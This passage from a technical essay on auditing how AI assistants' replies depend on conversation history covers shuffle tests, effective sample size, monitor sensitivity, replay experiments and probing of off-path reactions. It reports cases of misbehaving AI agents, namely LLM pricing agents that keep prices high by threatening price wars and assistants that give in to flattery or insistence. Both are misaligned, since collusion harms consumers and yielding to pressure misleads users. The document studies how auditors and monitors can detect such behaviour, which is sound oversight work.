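Shuffling the replies within each conversation can distinguish a simple mixture from a tendency to repeat the last reply. The auditor counts how often adjacent replies match, then shuffles each conversation's replies 9,999 times, counting again after each shuffle. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffles with at least as many matches as the original, divided by 10,000. If each conversation has its own fixed agreement rate and no other dependence, every order of its replies is equally likely, so the test has the correct size even with few conversations. This is the method of Pethel and Hahs applied one order lower, because a shuffle preserves the number of each kind of reply but not the number of each kind of transition.

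The table shows the expected results for ten-turn conversations with three assistants:

| Assistant | Adjacent replies that match | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, with two groups of users (90% and 10% agreement) | 82% | 82% |
| Repeats its last reply 80% of the time | 80% | 63% |
| Memoryless, with five easy messages (90% agreement) then five hard ones (10%) | 75% | 46% |

The shuffle correctly clears the first assistant and flags the second. It wrongly flags the third because shuffling also destroys the trend from easy to hard messages. If every conversation uses the same messages in the same order, the auditor can instead shuffle replies between conversations, keeping each reply at its original turn. This preserves the trend but destroys differences between conversations, so it would wrongly flag the first assistant.

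If the auditor randomises the order of the messages beforehand, as Simhi and colleagues did in one experiment, there is no systematic trend and shuffling whole turns is valid. This isn't possible with logs, because users choose their own messages. A user who is refused may rephrase the same forbidden request and be refused again, in which case the two refusals are connected because the user repeated the request. Shuffling only among turns with similar messages helps if the auditor can judge which messages are similar enough.

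The grader can create a similar pattern. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) used a language model to label replies as manipulative or not. Each new batch included the model's previous five rows of labels, so some of the persistence in the labels may come from the grader. Grading each reply without the earlier labels removes this source of dependence.

Shuffling can also miss strong memory. Suppose an assistant agrees with probability (1 + past agreements)/(2 + past replies). It starts at 50%, and after ten agreements in a row it agrees with probability 11/12. Any sequence with a agreements and d disagreements has probability a! d!/(a + d + 1)!, whatever their order. The recorded order is therefore no more likely than any shuffled one, so comparing them cannot reveal the memory.

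Now suppose a memoryless assistant faces a different topic in each conversation, and its agreement rate p for that topic is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of the same sequence is the average of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵈ over all values of p, which is also a! d!/(a + d + 1)!. The two assistants produce identically distributed labels, so no analysis of the labels alone can tell them apart, even though only the first has true state dependence. The auditor would need to know the topics or control the history, for example by writing a different earlier reply into the conversation.

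### Treating turns as independent observations

Dependence between turns also makes results look more precise than they are. Autocorrelation measures how strongly successive values in a series are related, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. For n turns with an autocorrelation of ρ between neighbours, a standard approximation gives the number of independent observations that would carry as much information about the average:

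n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With an autocorrelation of 0.5, 300 turns provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. The assistant that repeats itself 80% of the time has an autocorrelation of 0.6, so 300 of its replies provide only as much information as 75 independent ones.

For a correlation between two series, such as reply length and a manipulation label, what matters is the product of their autocorrelations:

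n_eff = n(1 − ρ₁ρ₂)/(1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

If both autocorrelations are 0.5, 300 turns are equivalent to 180 independent ones. If either series has no autocorrelation, the effective sample size is the full number of turns. Schessl uses the first formula, which is the extreme case ρ₂ = 1, as a conservative bound.

Schessl applied these corrections to 202 conversations between people and AI systems, containing 11,639 pairs of messages and replies, and tested 113 links between automatic measurements of the conversation and labels such as manipulation. When Schessl treated the turns as independent, 65 links were significant, but 30 of these (46.2%) failed a stricter test. To pass, a link had to be significant both after the two-series correction and when Schessl repeatedly drew whole conversations at random and recalculated the correlation.

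The 46.2% is not an estimate of the share of false findings, because the stricter test is also more likely to miss real links. The figure falls to 36.1% with a different treatment of missing values at the start of conversations. One user supplied 79.1% of the turns. But links that passed the stricter test replicated more often in 36 conversations that Schessl had set aside (10 of 35, compared with 2 of 21 for the others).

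All 65 results would have passed under the formula for two series. Resampling whole conversations, which also accounts for differences between conversations, removed 30 of them. When Schessl subtracted each conversation's own average from both series, 19 of the 35 remaining correlations lost more than half their strength and two changed sign. Much of the apparent relationship between turns came from differences between conversations, as in the example of the two groups of users.

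Resampling whole conversations doesn't remove trends within them. One surviving measurement used a window of recent turns that took about 20 turns to fill. Its correlation with the manipulation label was −0.127 over all turns but 0.008 once the window was full. Early in conversations, the measurement almost always rose and manipulation labels were less common, which was enough to create the negative correlation.

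Caie and Blohm found the same kind of error in simulations of two unrelated series. False correlations became more common as each series depended more on its own past. In Schessl's simulations, when each series depended on its own past, the ordinary test gave false positives in up to 70.6% of cases and the stricter test in at most 6.2%.

The problem is smaller when the labels don't persist. In three public collections of conversations between people, the labels had little or no positive autocorrelation, and only 0% to 5.3% of the significant results failed the stricter test.

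Shuffling can mislead here too, because it destroys the labels' persistence, and persistence makes chance correlations more common. Schessl counted 1,231 significant correlations within individual conversations, compared with about 510 after shuffling the labels. Schessl also rotated the labels, moving the whole series along by a random number of turns and wrapping the end round to the beginning. Rotation preserves nearly all of the persistence, and it gave about 1,004 correlations. The real excess over chance was therefore about 23%, whereas shuffling had put it at 142%.

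### What one long conversation can reveal

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect a model deteriorating during a single conversation. The test set, CDR-Stream, contains 100-turn dialogues about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers and project schedules. Each message contains some changes and a question about the current state, such as how many crates a warehouse now holds. A program calculates the correct answer at every turn, and Şenol adjusted the difficulty to suit each model.

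Three models from 2024 and 2025 each completed 30 dialogues. When they received the full conversation as input, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It also fell sharply in dialogues where the questions stayed easy. When the models instead received the current message and a correct summary of the state, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 65% to 71%.

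The summary shortened the input, removed the model's earlier replies and supplied the correct state, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. In a separate experiment on short maths problems, Şenol removed only the earlier replies, and the success rate rose by 21 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 29 for Mistral-7B. Newer models may not collapse in the same way. Şenol reports that Gemma 4 31B, a stronger open model, remained too accurate for the test's difficulty scale even at the hardest levels.

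A monitor in ordinary use has no correct answers to check replies against, so Şenol looked for other warning signs, but none worked reliably. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and a score for logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that has lost track of the state can still reason consistently from the wrong figures.

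Even a monitor that knows the correct answers learns little from one conversation. Suppose it tracks accuracy over the last W turns, averaged over m conversations, and raises an alarm when accuracy falls below a threshold. Let p₀ be the normal accuracy and p₁ the accuracy after a drop of δ. If the answers are independent, detecting the drop with 5% false alarms and 80% power requires approximately

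δ ≥ [1.64√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]/√(mW)

With a normal accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 turns, the smallest drop that a single check can detect is 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six and 5 for eighteen. If the monitor checks at each of the 67 turns from 34 to 100, these figures rise to 38, 15 and 9. Dependence between turns raises them further. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, a 20-turn window gives only as much information as about seven independent answers, and the smallest detectable drop for a single check of one conversation rises from 24 points to roughly 41.

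Şenol's simulated detectors were less sensitive than this bound. With one conversation, they reached 80% detection within 33 turns only when accuracy fell by about 50 points, while the planned changes in difficulty caused drops of 10 to 30. Combining six conversations at the same turn lowered the smallest detectable drop to 20 points, and combining eighteen lowered it to 10.

The collapse in CDR-Stream begins at the first turn, so a monitor that learns what is normal from the first 20 or 30 turns includes the failure in its baseline. Setting the threshold from separate healthy conversations avoids this but requires many of them. If 12 healthy conversations produce no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be 22%. Confirming a rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 conversations without a false alarm.

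## Replaying one message after different histories

An auditor can't tell from logs alone whether an assistant agrees more readily each time it agrees or is memoryless and has users who bring different topics. The auditor can tell them apart by sending the same message after different histories. For example, the assistant from the previous section agrees with probability (1 + past agreements)/(2 + past replies). The auditor writes a conversation in which this assistant has agreed ten times, makes a copy in which it has disagreed ten times, and ends both with the same message. The assistant agrees with that message 11/12 of the time in the first conversation and 1/12 in the second. The memoryless assistant agrees equally often in both, because its reply depends only on the final message.

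### Measuring the history effect

For a message m and two histories h and h′, the history effect is the total variation distance between the two reply distributions:

D(m; h, h′) = ½ Σ |K(r | m, h) − K(r | m, h′)|

The sum runs over all possible replies r. A system is memoryless exactly when D is zero for every message and every pair of histories. In the example above, D is 10/12, or 0.83.

Copying a conversation removes the confounding found in logs, because both sides of the comparison come from the same conversation and share its topic and final message.

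Long replies almost never repeat word for word, so an auditor can't estimate D by counting identical texts. The auditor can instead grade each reply, for example as correct or incorrect, and compare the rates. D is the largest difference in the probability of any event, so a true difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy means D is at least 0.2. D can be above zero even when accuracy is equal, because the replies may differ in some other way.

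If a model reveals its token probabilities, the auditor can compare them without grading the replies. In *IHDec*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) deleted all the text from one speaker and measured how much the probabilities for the reply's first token changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like total variation distance, is zero only for identical distributions. One of their models was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to prioritise the system prompt over the user. When this model obeyed the system prompt in single-turn tests, the prompt generally had more influence than the user's text. In multi-turn tests, the prompt no longer generally had more influence, even when the model obeyed it. The method misses differences that emerge after the first token, and deleting text also shortens the input.

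### How to run a replay test

A careful replay test has six parts:

1. Fix the final message. It should make sense after every history in the test, which rules out messages like "Why?".
2. Copy the conversation and edit its past, changing one thing at a time, such as a single reply or the tone of the user's messages.
3. Sample many replies after each version. Alternate between versions, so that an update to the system affects both.
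4. Replay the original conversation without edits too, and use those replies as the baseline. The reply in the log is only one sample.
5. Match the length of the histories, in tokens if possible.
6. Vary content and order separately. Rewriting a turn in its place tests content, and swapping two turns without rewriting them tests order.

If the failure rate is 10% after one history and 20% after another, the auditor needs about 200 replies after each for 80% power.

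In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) built conversations of up to eight user messages, each of which makes sense by itself. A model answered the last message once in a fresh chat and once after the earlier turns, and GPT-4.1 chose the better answer. If the earlier turns had no effect, each answer would win half the time. The answer given after the earlier turns won 40.2% of the time for GPT-5 Chat, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 53.2% for Qwen3 8B.

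This design compares responses with and without a history, so the difference could come from the mere presence of earlier turns. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) uses three conditions: no earlier user turn, a neutral one, and one in which the user shows a bias such as anchoring. Comparing the first two conditions measures the effect of having any earlier conversation, and comparing the last two measures the effect of the bias.

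*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) kept the history's length constant and varied the share of the model's earlier answers that were wrong. At each turn, the model looked up a number and added it to a running total, and the researchers measured its accuracy at turn 100. After an error-free history, the largest models were almost always right, so length alone did them little harm. They became less accurate as the share of errors rose. This steady trend is more convincing than a single comparison, because an accidental feature of one edited history is unlikely to produce it. Qwen3 models that reason before answering, however, stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

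Neutral filler can itself affect a model's reply. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated passages of the same length. In one case the model apologised, saying that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". An auditor can use several kinds of filler to check whether the result depends on which one is used.

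Huang and colleagues used the filler to study errors that spread from one reply to the next. In one example, a user asked for code based on one method and later asked for a different method, but the new code kept a setting from the first method. An automated judge found such errors in 104 of 729 replies. The three most common types accounted for 96 cases, and all 96 disappeared when filler replaced the earlier replies.

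That result is less decisive than it sounds. A model can't copy an error from a reply that has been removed, so the judge had few copied errors to find. Some of the errors might also have disappeared in an unedited replay, because the model would have written a new answer.

### Changing several turns together

Editing one earlier reply at a time can hide a history effect if the auditor looks only at averages. Consider the exclusive-or assistant again, whose third reply is A if exactly one of its first two replies was A. The auditor collects many conversations in which the first two replies were fair coin tosses, then sets the first reply to D or A and replays the third turn. The table shows how often the third reply is A:

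| | Second reply D | Second reply A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply D | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| First reply A | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Changing the first reply reverses the third reply in every conversation but leaves the average at 50%. The auditor can find the rule by setting both earlier replies and sampling the third reply after each of the four combinations. When the second reply is held fixed, changing the first has an effect of 1, the largest possible.

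Other rules stay hidden even when the auditor examines each conversation separately. For example, an assistant that gives in only after both flattery and insistence will not react if the auditor adds just one of them to a neutral conversation.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since two versions of each of nine earlier turns make 512 histories. An auditor who has already found two histories with a large effect D between them can narrow the search. If the histories differ in k turns, the auditor can turn one into the other by changing those turns one at a time. By the triangle inequality, the effects of the k steps add up to at least D, so at least one step has an effect of D/k or more. This helps to locate influential turns, but it does not guarantee that any single edit to the original conversation will have an effect, because the influential step may come after other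 turns have been changed.

### Tasks revealed piece by piece

Much of the evidence on multi-turn performance uses a design from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split tasks that fit in one message into pieces, or shards. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get to 60. The sharded version has five shards: the question, the reason for making snowballs, the rate, the target and the melting. A second language model plays the user and reveals at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation best.

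Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. The 600 tasks involved code, database queries, calls to software tools, maths, descriptions of tables and summaries of documents. When the models received all the pieces of a task as a list in one message, their scores were 95.1% of those on the original wording, so splitting the task lost little information. When they received the pieces over several turns, their scores fell by an average of 39%.

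This fall is not a history effect as defined above, because the final messages differ. In the sharded conversation, the last message may mention only the melting. A memoryless system would fail because it would no longer have the question, and its score would fall further than that of any of the 15 models. A large fall can therefore mean either that a model uses its history too little or that its history misleads it.

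One additional experiment by Laban and colleagues comes much closer to a replay test. After a sharded conversation, the user sent one more message restating all the pieces. The models also received the same information as a list in a fresh chat. On four of the task types, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the list and 76.6 with the restatement, while GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 and 66.5. The last message contained all the necessary information in both cases, so the earlier turns lowered the scores.

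The conversations also varied much more from run to run. Laban and colleagues repeated each task ten times and measured the gap between a good run (the 90th percentile) and a bad one (the 10th). The gap more than doubled when they split the task across several messages. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes the deliberate randomness in choosing words, reduced GPT-4o's gap to 2.8 points with one message. In sharded conversations the gap was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user at temperature 0 as well. Small differences between runs remain at temperature 0, and a single different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Auditors therefore need repeated samples even from a system that is supposed to be deterministic.

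### Removing a model's own earlier replies

Li, Fu and colleagues (2027), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used sharded tasks, which are given in pieces over several messages, to measure how a model's own earlier replies affect its final answer. They gave 627 tasks from the same six families to five models at temperature 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, receiving the task in pieces lowered the average score by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest when given the whole task in one message but did not have the smallest loss, so single-message scores did not predict which model would lose the least.

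Li and colleagues then took each finished conversation, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. In a second experiment, called Turn Surgery, they replaced one earlier reply at a time and had the model rewrite all the replies after it. An edit could therefore affect the last reply directly or through the replies in between.

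| Replies replaced | Baseline | Conversations | Change in score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier replies | Recorded score | 2,973 | +0.027 (0.013 to 0.041) |
| All earlier replies, smaller sample | Recorded score | 264 | +0.069 (0.024 to 0.115) |
| All earlier replies, with filler of equal length | Recorded score | The same 264 | +0.068 (0.027 to 0.110) |
| All earlier replies | Unedited replay | 40 (Qwen only) | +0.358 (0.215 to 0.510) |
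| One reply at a time | Recorded score | 237 selected failures | +0.148 (0.116 to 0.180) |
| One reply at a time | Unedited replay | The same 40 | +0.085 (0.027 to 0.154) |

The average gain of 0.027 is only about 15% of the average loss from receiving the task in pieces, but the effect varied by task and model. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software tools and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts of code are useful to build on. Four of the models improved on average, while DeepSeek's score fell by 0.149.

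Opposite changes in individual conversations also cancel out in the pass rate. Of the 1,924 conversations with a pass-or-fail score, 303 changed from fail to pass and 195 from pass to fail. The outcome changed in 26% of conversations, but the pass rate rose by only 5.6 percentage points. Some of these changes would have happened without any edit, because the model wrote a new final answer each time.

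Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the history. To test whether this explained the gain, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until the filler had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 0.068, almost the same as the 0.069 from the single word on the same conversations. This makes length an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because they matched the number of words, and the number of tokens still differed substantially for Qwen. A reply that repeats one word hundreds of times is also an odd history.

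Turn Surgery selected 237 conversations in which the model had done well when given the whole task in one message and clearly worse when given it in pieces. In 151 of them (63.7%), replacing at least one earlier reply raised the final score, and in 100 of those 151, more than one replacement helped. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% did harm.

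The 63.7% is not the share of failures caused by a bad earlier reply, because Li and colleagues tried about six replacements per conversation, and each gave the model another chance at a task it had failed. If rerunning a conversation unchanged produced a pass 10% of the time, six independent attempts would produce at least one pass in 47% of conversations (1 − 0.9⁶). At least one replacement produced a pass in 48.4% of the 157 selected conversations with a pass-or-fail score. These conversations had all originally failed, so any change in their scores could only be an improvement.

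To control for this, Li and colleagues also had Qwen rewrite the later replies in 40 of its conversations without replacing anything. Turn Surgery still scored 0.085 higher than this unedited replay on average. Of 219 replacements, 57 gave a higher score than the unedited replay, 127 the same score and 35 a lower one. This is good evidence that the earlier replies themselves mattered, although it covers only one model. Qwen also had the largest loss of the five models, so the others may gain less.

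Replacing all the earlier replies in these 40 conversations produced a much larger gain, 0.358, probably because of how the conversations were selected. They include conversations that had gone badly, which left more room for improvement than in the full set of 2,973.

Even at temperature 0, the results were only partly repeatable. For 60 conversations, Li and colleagues took the replacement with the largest effect and ran it twice more. In 43 of the 60, the outcome (helped, harmed or changed nothing) was the same in all three runs. The largest effect in a first run is often partly due to chance, so this sample probably understates how stable the method is for a typical replacement.

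The influential replies were not concentrated near the end of the conversation. The correlation between a replacement's effect and its distance from the final message was −0.005, so an auditor who edits only recent turns could miss many influential replies. Within the same conversation, helpful replacements changed Qwen's internal state more than ineffective ones did, but no single internal measurement identified the helpful ones across all three task families that Li and colleagues examined.

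### Separating the number of turns from the amount of text

Longer conversations usually have more turns and more text. Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PINGEVAL*, separated the two by giving language models a fixed amount of text to divide over different numbers of turns. Two players cooperate in games where each has information the other needs. In one game, the first player describes a photograph and the second has to find it among six. Each player may use 128 tokens in total, and the two exchange 2, 4, 8 or 16 messages. The paper counts each message as a turn, but by the definition used here, these games last one to eight turns.

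Players could spread any two-message conversation over 16 messages, so good players should do at least as well with more messages. The models mostly did not improve, and in the two games about choosing an image, all of them got worse. On questions about a pair of images, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 61.5% with two messages to 58.8% with 16 when it reasoned before replying. Without that reasoning, its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 59.3%.

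Models can use different amounts of text under a fixed limit. With 16 messages available in the photograph game, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average before it settled on an answer. The players therefore exchanged less text in the longer format, and stopping too early explains much of the decline. In a game about finding the one person who appears in two lists, scores rose with the number of messages, even for a simple program that guessed at random, because more messages allowed more guesses.

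An auditor can apply the same idea to a replay test by presenting the same 1,000 words of history as either one long exchange or ten short ones, followed by the same final message. Because the auditor writes the history, the amount of text is equal in both versions. To test the effect of length, the auditor can keep the ten exchanges and double the number of words in each.

### Is every conversation just one long prompt?

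A developer might argue that single-input tests make multi-turn tests unnecessary, because a language model receives the whole conversation as a single input each time it replies.

If a model is stateless, one call containing the whole conversation samples from the same distribution of replies as a conversation held turn by turn. To test the tenth turn, an auditor can therefore write the first nine and generate only one reply. Fresh-session tests are still not enough, because their history is always empty.

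The input has to match a real conversation, including the labels that show who wrote each part, because developers train models to treat the speakers differently. Liu and colleagues describe an order of priority in which the system prompt comes first, followed by the user, the model's own earlier replies, and outside data such as retrieved documents. If an auditor pastes a transcript into one user message, the model's earlier replies become text the user has quoted, and the model may respond differently. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler because the filler had replaced its own replies.

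Outside auditors also cannot supply the complete input to some systems, which may add memories from other sessions or encrypted reasoning from earlier turns.

Even with full access, an auditor who accepts the objection must still choose which inputs to test. If each turn has only two kinds of message and two kinds of reply, there are 262,144 (4⁹) possible histories of nine turns. A developer who tests a million single inputs may not include one in which the model has already given in to the user three times.

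### Scripted and self-generated histories

Histories that an auditor writes can also differ from those the system would produce. *CONFETTI* (2025), which tests how well models call software tools in conversation, places correct replies in the history before each turn it scores. The paper warns that this can inflate scores on later turns, because a model can copy the style of the correct replies or learn from them which tools to use. In ordinary use, the model would have to work with its own earlier replies, including any mistakes.

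Huang and colleagues found that the source of the assistant's earlier replies can even reverse a result. They compared conversations that kept those replies with conversations that replaced them with a short placeholder. When the replies came from the original logs, written by other models, two of the four models did better with the replies kept, but the same two did better with the placeholder when the replies were their own. Some of the differences were small, but an auditor who used only the logs would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how these two models handle their own replies.

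The source of the earlier replies does not always matter so much. Graf and colleagues replaced the earlier replies in their conversations with those of a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. This changed the share of comparisons won by the answer given in conversation by no more than two percentage points for six versions of the open model Olmo 3.

A scripted history can also show a large effect that rarely matters in practice. Suppose an assistant fails at turn ten 50% of the time when the script makes it accept a false claim at turn three, and 1% of the time otherwise. The replay test correctly finds a difference of 49 percentage points. But if the assistant accepts such claims in only 2% of its own conversations, its overall failure rate at turn ten is about 2% (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01). To estimate that rate, the auditor has to let the assistant write its own replies.

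The two approaches work well together. The auditor can let the system hold a whole conversation, then send a fixed final message and compare the answer with one from a fresh chat, much as Laban and colleagues did with their restated tasks. The comparison shows whether realistic histories affect the answer, and scripted edits to the same conversations can then show which turns are responsible.

### Users who adapt

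When an auditor edits an early reply and replays the recorded messages, the user's later messages stay the same, although a real user might have objected, asked something else or left. Some recorded messages may no longer make sense, such as a complaint about an error that the edited reply doesn't contain. Li and colleagues accept this limitation and describe their results as effects for a given sequence of user messages.

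A replay test can miss harm that a reply causes by changing what the user does next. Suppose an assistant praises a risky investment plan at turn two, the user then asks how to borrow more money for it, and the assistant explains how at turn three. If the assistant would have given the same explanation in a fresh chat, a replay test correctly finds no history effect on that answer, even though the user might never have asked without the praise.

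To include such effects, the auditor needs a user who responds to what the assistant wrote. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test for social bias, uses a language model to write each user message from the conversation so far, such as a request to explain the assistant's last answer. The results then depend partly on how well the simulated user imitates real people. The user simulator in the sharded tasks, for instance, always reveals everything the model needs by the end and never gives up in frustration.

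Adaptive users also bring back the confounding that replay removes. If an edited reply leads the user to send different messages, even a memoryless system may answer differently. To control for this, the auditor can end both conversations with the same message. A difference in the answers to that message is a history effect, while earlier differences may come from the user, the system or both.

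## Reactions that ordinary conversations never trigger

A replay test lets the auditor choose the history. Some behaviour can't be found any other way, because it follows only histories that never occur in ordinary use. Logs of ordinary use don't contain it, so no statistic computed from them can reveal it, even one that uses whole conversations.

### Three players with the same record

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard game for studying cooperation. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Each round counts as a turn, and the earlier rounds are the history. Consider three players:

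- Always cooperate ignores the history.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until its partner first defects, and never cooperates again.

Against a partner who always cooperates, all three cooperate in every round, so their records are identical however long the game lasts. Now suppose the partner defects once, in round 3, and then goes back to cooperating:

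| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner (scripted) | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D |

Round 4 separates always cooperate from the other two strategies, and round 5 separates tit-for-tat from grim trigger, but only because the partner returned to cooperation. If the partner had kept defecting, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would both have defected from round 4 onwards.

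The test takes only a few games once the auditor knows which history to create. Suppose the players are unreliable, so that in round 5 tit-for-tat cooperates 90% of the time and grim trigger 10%. An auditor who plays five games and goes by the majority of the round-5 moves will mistake one strategy for the other less than 1% of the time.

The same limit applies to conversations. Let U(m | h) be the probability that users send message m after history h. The probability of a complete conversation is the product, over all its turns, of U(m | h) × K(r | m, h). If users never produce a certain history, every conversation that contains it has probability zero, however the system would reply. Two systems that differ only after such histories therefore have the same joint distribution of complete conversations. By the equal-distribution argument, any test on their logs has power equal to its size.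 Examining more turns together can overcome the limits of pairwise statistics, but it does not help here.

A support bot might quote lower prices after a customer threatens to leave. If no customer in the logs makes that threat, the bot's logs look the same as those of a bot that doesn't lower its prices in response.

In game theory, *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games* (2024) calls a situation "off-path" if play reaches it with probability zero. *Heuristics in experiments with infinitely large strategy spaces* (2020) notes that several strategies can lead to the same history, so the history alone doesn't identify an opponent's strategy.

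Scripting the partner's moves doesn't reach every off-path history. For example, one variant of grim trigger looks only at the previous round and cooperates only if both players cooperated in it. It plays like grim trigger against any partner, because its own defection stops it from cooperating again. To separate the two, the auditor has to write a false record in which the partner defected earlier but both players cooperated in the last round. Grim trigger defects after this record, and the variant cooperates. An auditor can give such a record to a language model that takes its history as text, but not to a program whose memory the auditor can't edit.

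### Punishment that sustains high prices

Off-path reactions matter most where they shape what happens on the path. Suppose two firms set prices with algorithms, and each earns 3 per period when both charge a high price. A firm that undercuts its rival once earns 5 in that period. If the rival responds with two periods of low prices, the firm earns 1 in each, for a total of 7, which is less than the 9 it would have earned by keeping its price high. If the rival ignored the cut, the total would be 11. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that firms may avoid profitable price cuts because a cut could start a price war.

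When the threat of a price war works, neither firm cuts its price and the war never happens. The price record is a flat line, which two firms that ignored each other could also produce. An audit of price levels can show that prices are high, but not that a threat keeps them high.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines collusion by how agents would react to a deviation, so it forces one language-model agent to deviate for a single period. The agent either cuts its price by 10% or chooses the most profitable response to its rival. The paper then compares the rival's reaction with that of a rival that does not punish deviations. Earlier work on language models had inferred punishment from correlations between one firm's price and its rival's past price, from what the agents wrote, or from resetting the agents with implanted plans.

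Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated pairs of learning algorithms whose only inputs were market prices and their own profits. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms learned punishments that made a one-period price change unprofitable.

A pricing algorithm's reaction to one forced price cut is still weak evidence that it follows a reward-and-punishment scheme. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) examines Q-learning, a basic method in which an algorithm learns by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. It cites a finding that price wars between such algorithms follow price rises as well as cuts, so the algorithms may be reacting to any unfamiliar price. It also cites work showing that strategies without a reward-and-punishment scheme can produce the pattern expected from one, in which the rival cuts its price,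 prices recover and the deviation is unprofitable. A systematic test would have to check every way one firm could deviate. Researchers have done this for two possible prices, but with fifteen there are too many deviations to list.

### Querying a pricing policy in every state

An auditor with access to the algorithms can ask how they would react without waiting for a price cut. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, suppose that the auditor can query frozen policies, which no longer learn and always choose the same price in the same situation. If the policies use only the last period's prices, the auditor can map all their reactions:

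1. List every possible pair of last-period prices. These are the states.
2. Ask each policy which price it would charge next in each state.
3. Draw an arrow from each state to the pair of prices that would follow.

Exactly one arrow leads out of each state, so every path ends in a state that leads back to itself or in a repeating cycle. Eschenbaum and Meylahn call such a state or cycle an attractor.

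Two firms choosing among three prices (the low competitive price, the high monopoly price and the midpoint) have nine possible states. In one competitive graph, all nine lead directly to both-low, where both firms charge the low price. In one collusive graph, both-high leads to itself, seven other states lead to both-low, and both-low leads to both-high. Any price cut therefore triggers one period of low prices before the firms return to the high price. Both-low is a bottleneck because those seven states can reach both-high only through it.

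For this three-price game, Eschenbaum and Meylahn know all 101 equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither firm can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The table shows the averages for three measures:

| Measure | Competitive price (28 equilibria) | Middle price (48) | Monopoly price (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most return paths through one state outside the attractor | 1.00 | 5.33 | 7.52 |
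| States that lead directly to the attractor | 6.75 | 4.33 | 2.48 |
| Average steps to the attractor | 0.85 | 1.38 | 1.96 |

In their example of a collusive equilibrium at the middle price, both firms switch to the low price after any departure from the middle price, upwards or downwards. Punishment by price war can therefore still deter price cuts even if it also follows price rises.

They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning algorithms with fifteen prices each, which gives 225 states. They compared each pair's graph with its profits, scaled so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level. The correlation with profits was 0.67 for the bottleneck measure, −0.67 for the number of states that lead directly to the attractor, and 0.57 for the average number of steps. These correlations have the same signs as in the three-price game.

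These correlations can help investigators choose which algorithms to examine, but a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in profits unexplained. Eschenbaum and Meylahn give no threshold for raising an alarm and say that the screen's result is not a finding of collusion. They also matched policies from separate training runs, which had never played each other. Collusion mostly broke down, and the average profit score fell from 0.65 to 0.14. The largest bottleneck in the rematched pairs' graphs still carried an average of 89 of a possible 224 paths, and its size was almost unrelated to profits.

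The measures also miss permanent punishment. In one such case, both-high leads to itself, and every other state leads to both-low, which also leads to itself. The firms can charge the high price indefinitely, but a single price cut ends the arrangement for good. This strategy, called grim trigger, needs only one period of memory because low prices in one period lead to low prices in the next. The graph splits into two pieces, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure only the larger one, which looks competitive. Of the 28 equilibria they class as competitive, 27 contain a permanent punishment of this kind.

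The auditor has already collected the answers that would reveal a permanent punishment. Knowing that both firms currently charge the high price, the auditor can start from that state, lower one firm's price and trace the firms' responses, which never lead back to the high price. The measures miss this because they ignore the price labels, which Eschenbaum and Meylahn leave out so that firms need to disclose less. Eschenbaum and Meylahn report that learned policies rarely contain permanent punishments, so missing them may matter less for algorithms that learn by trial and error than for ones designed to pass the audit.

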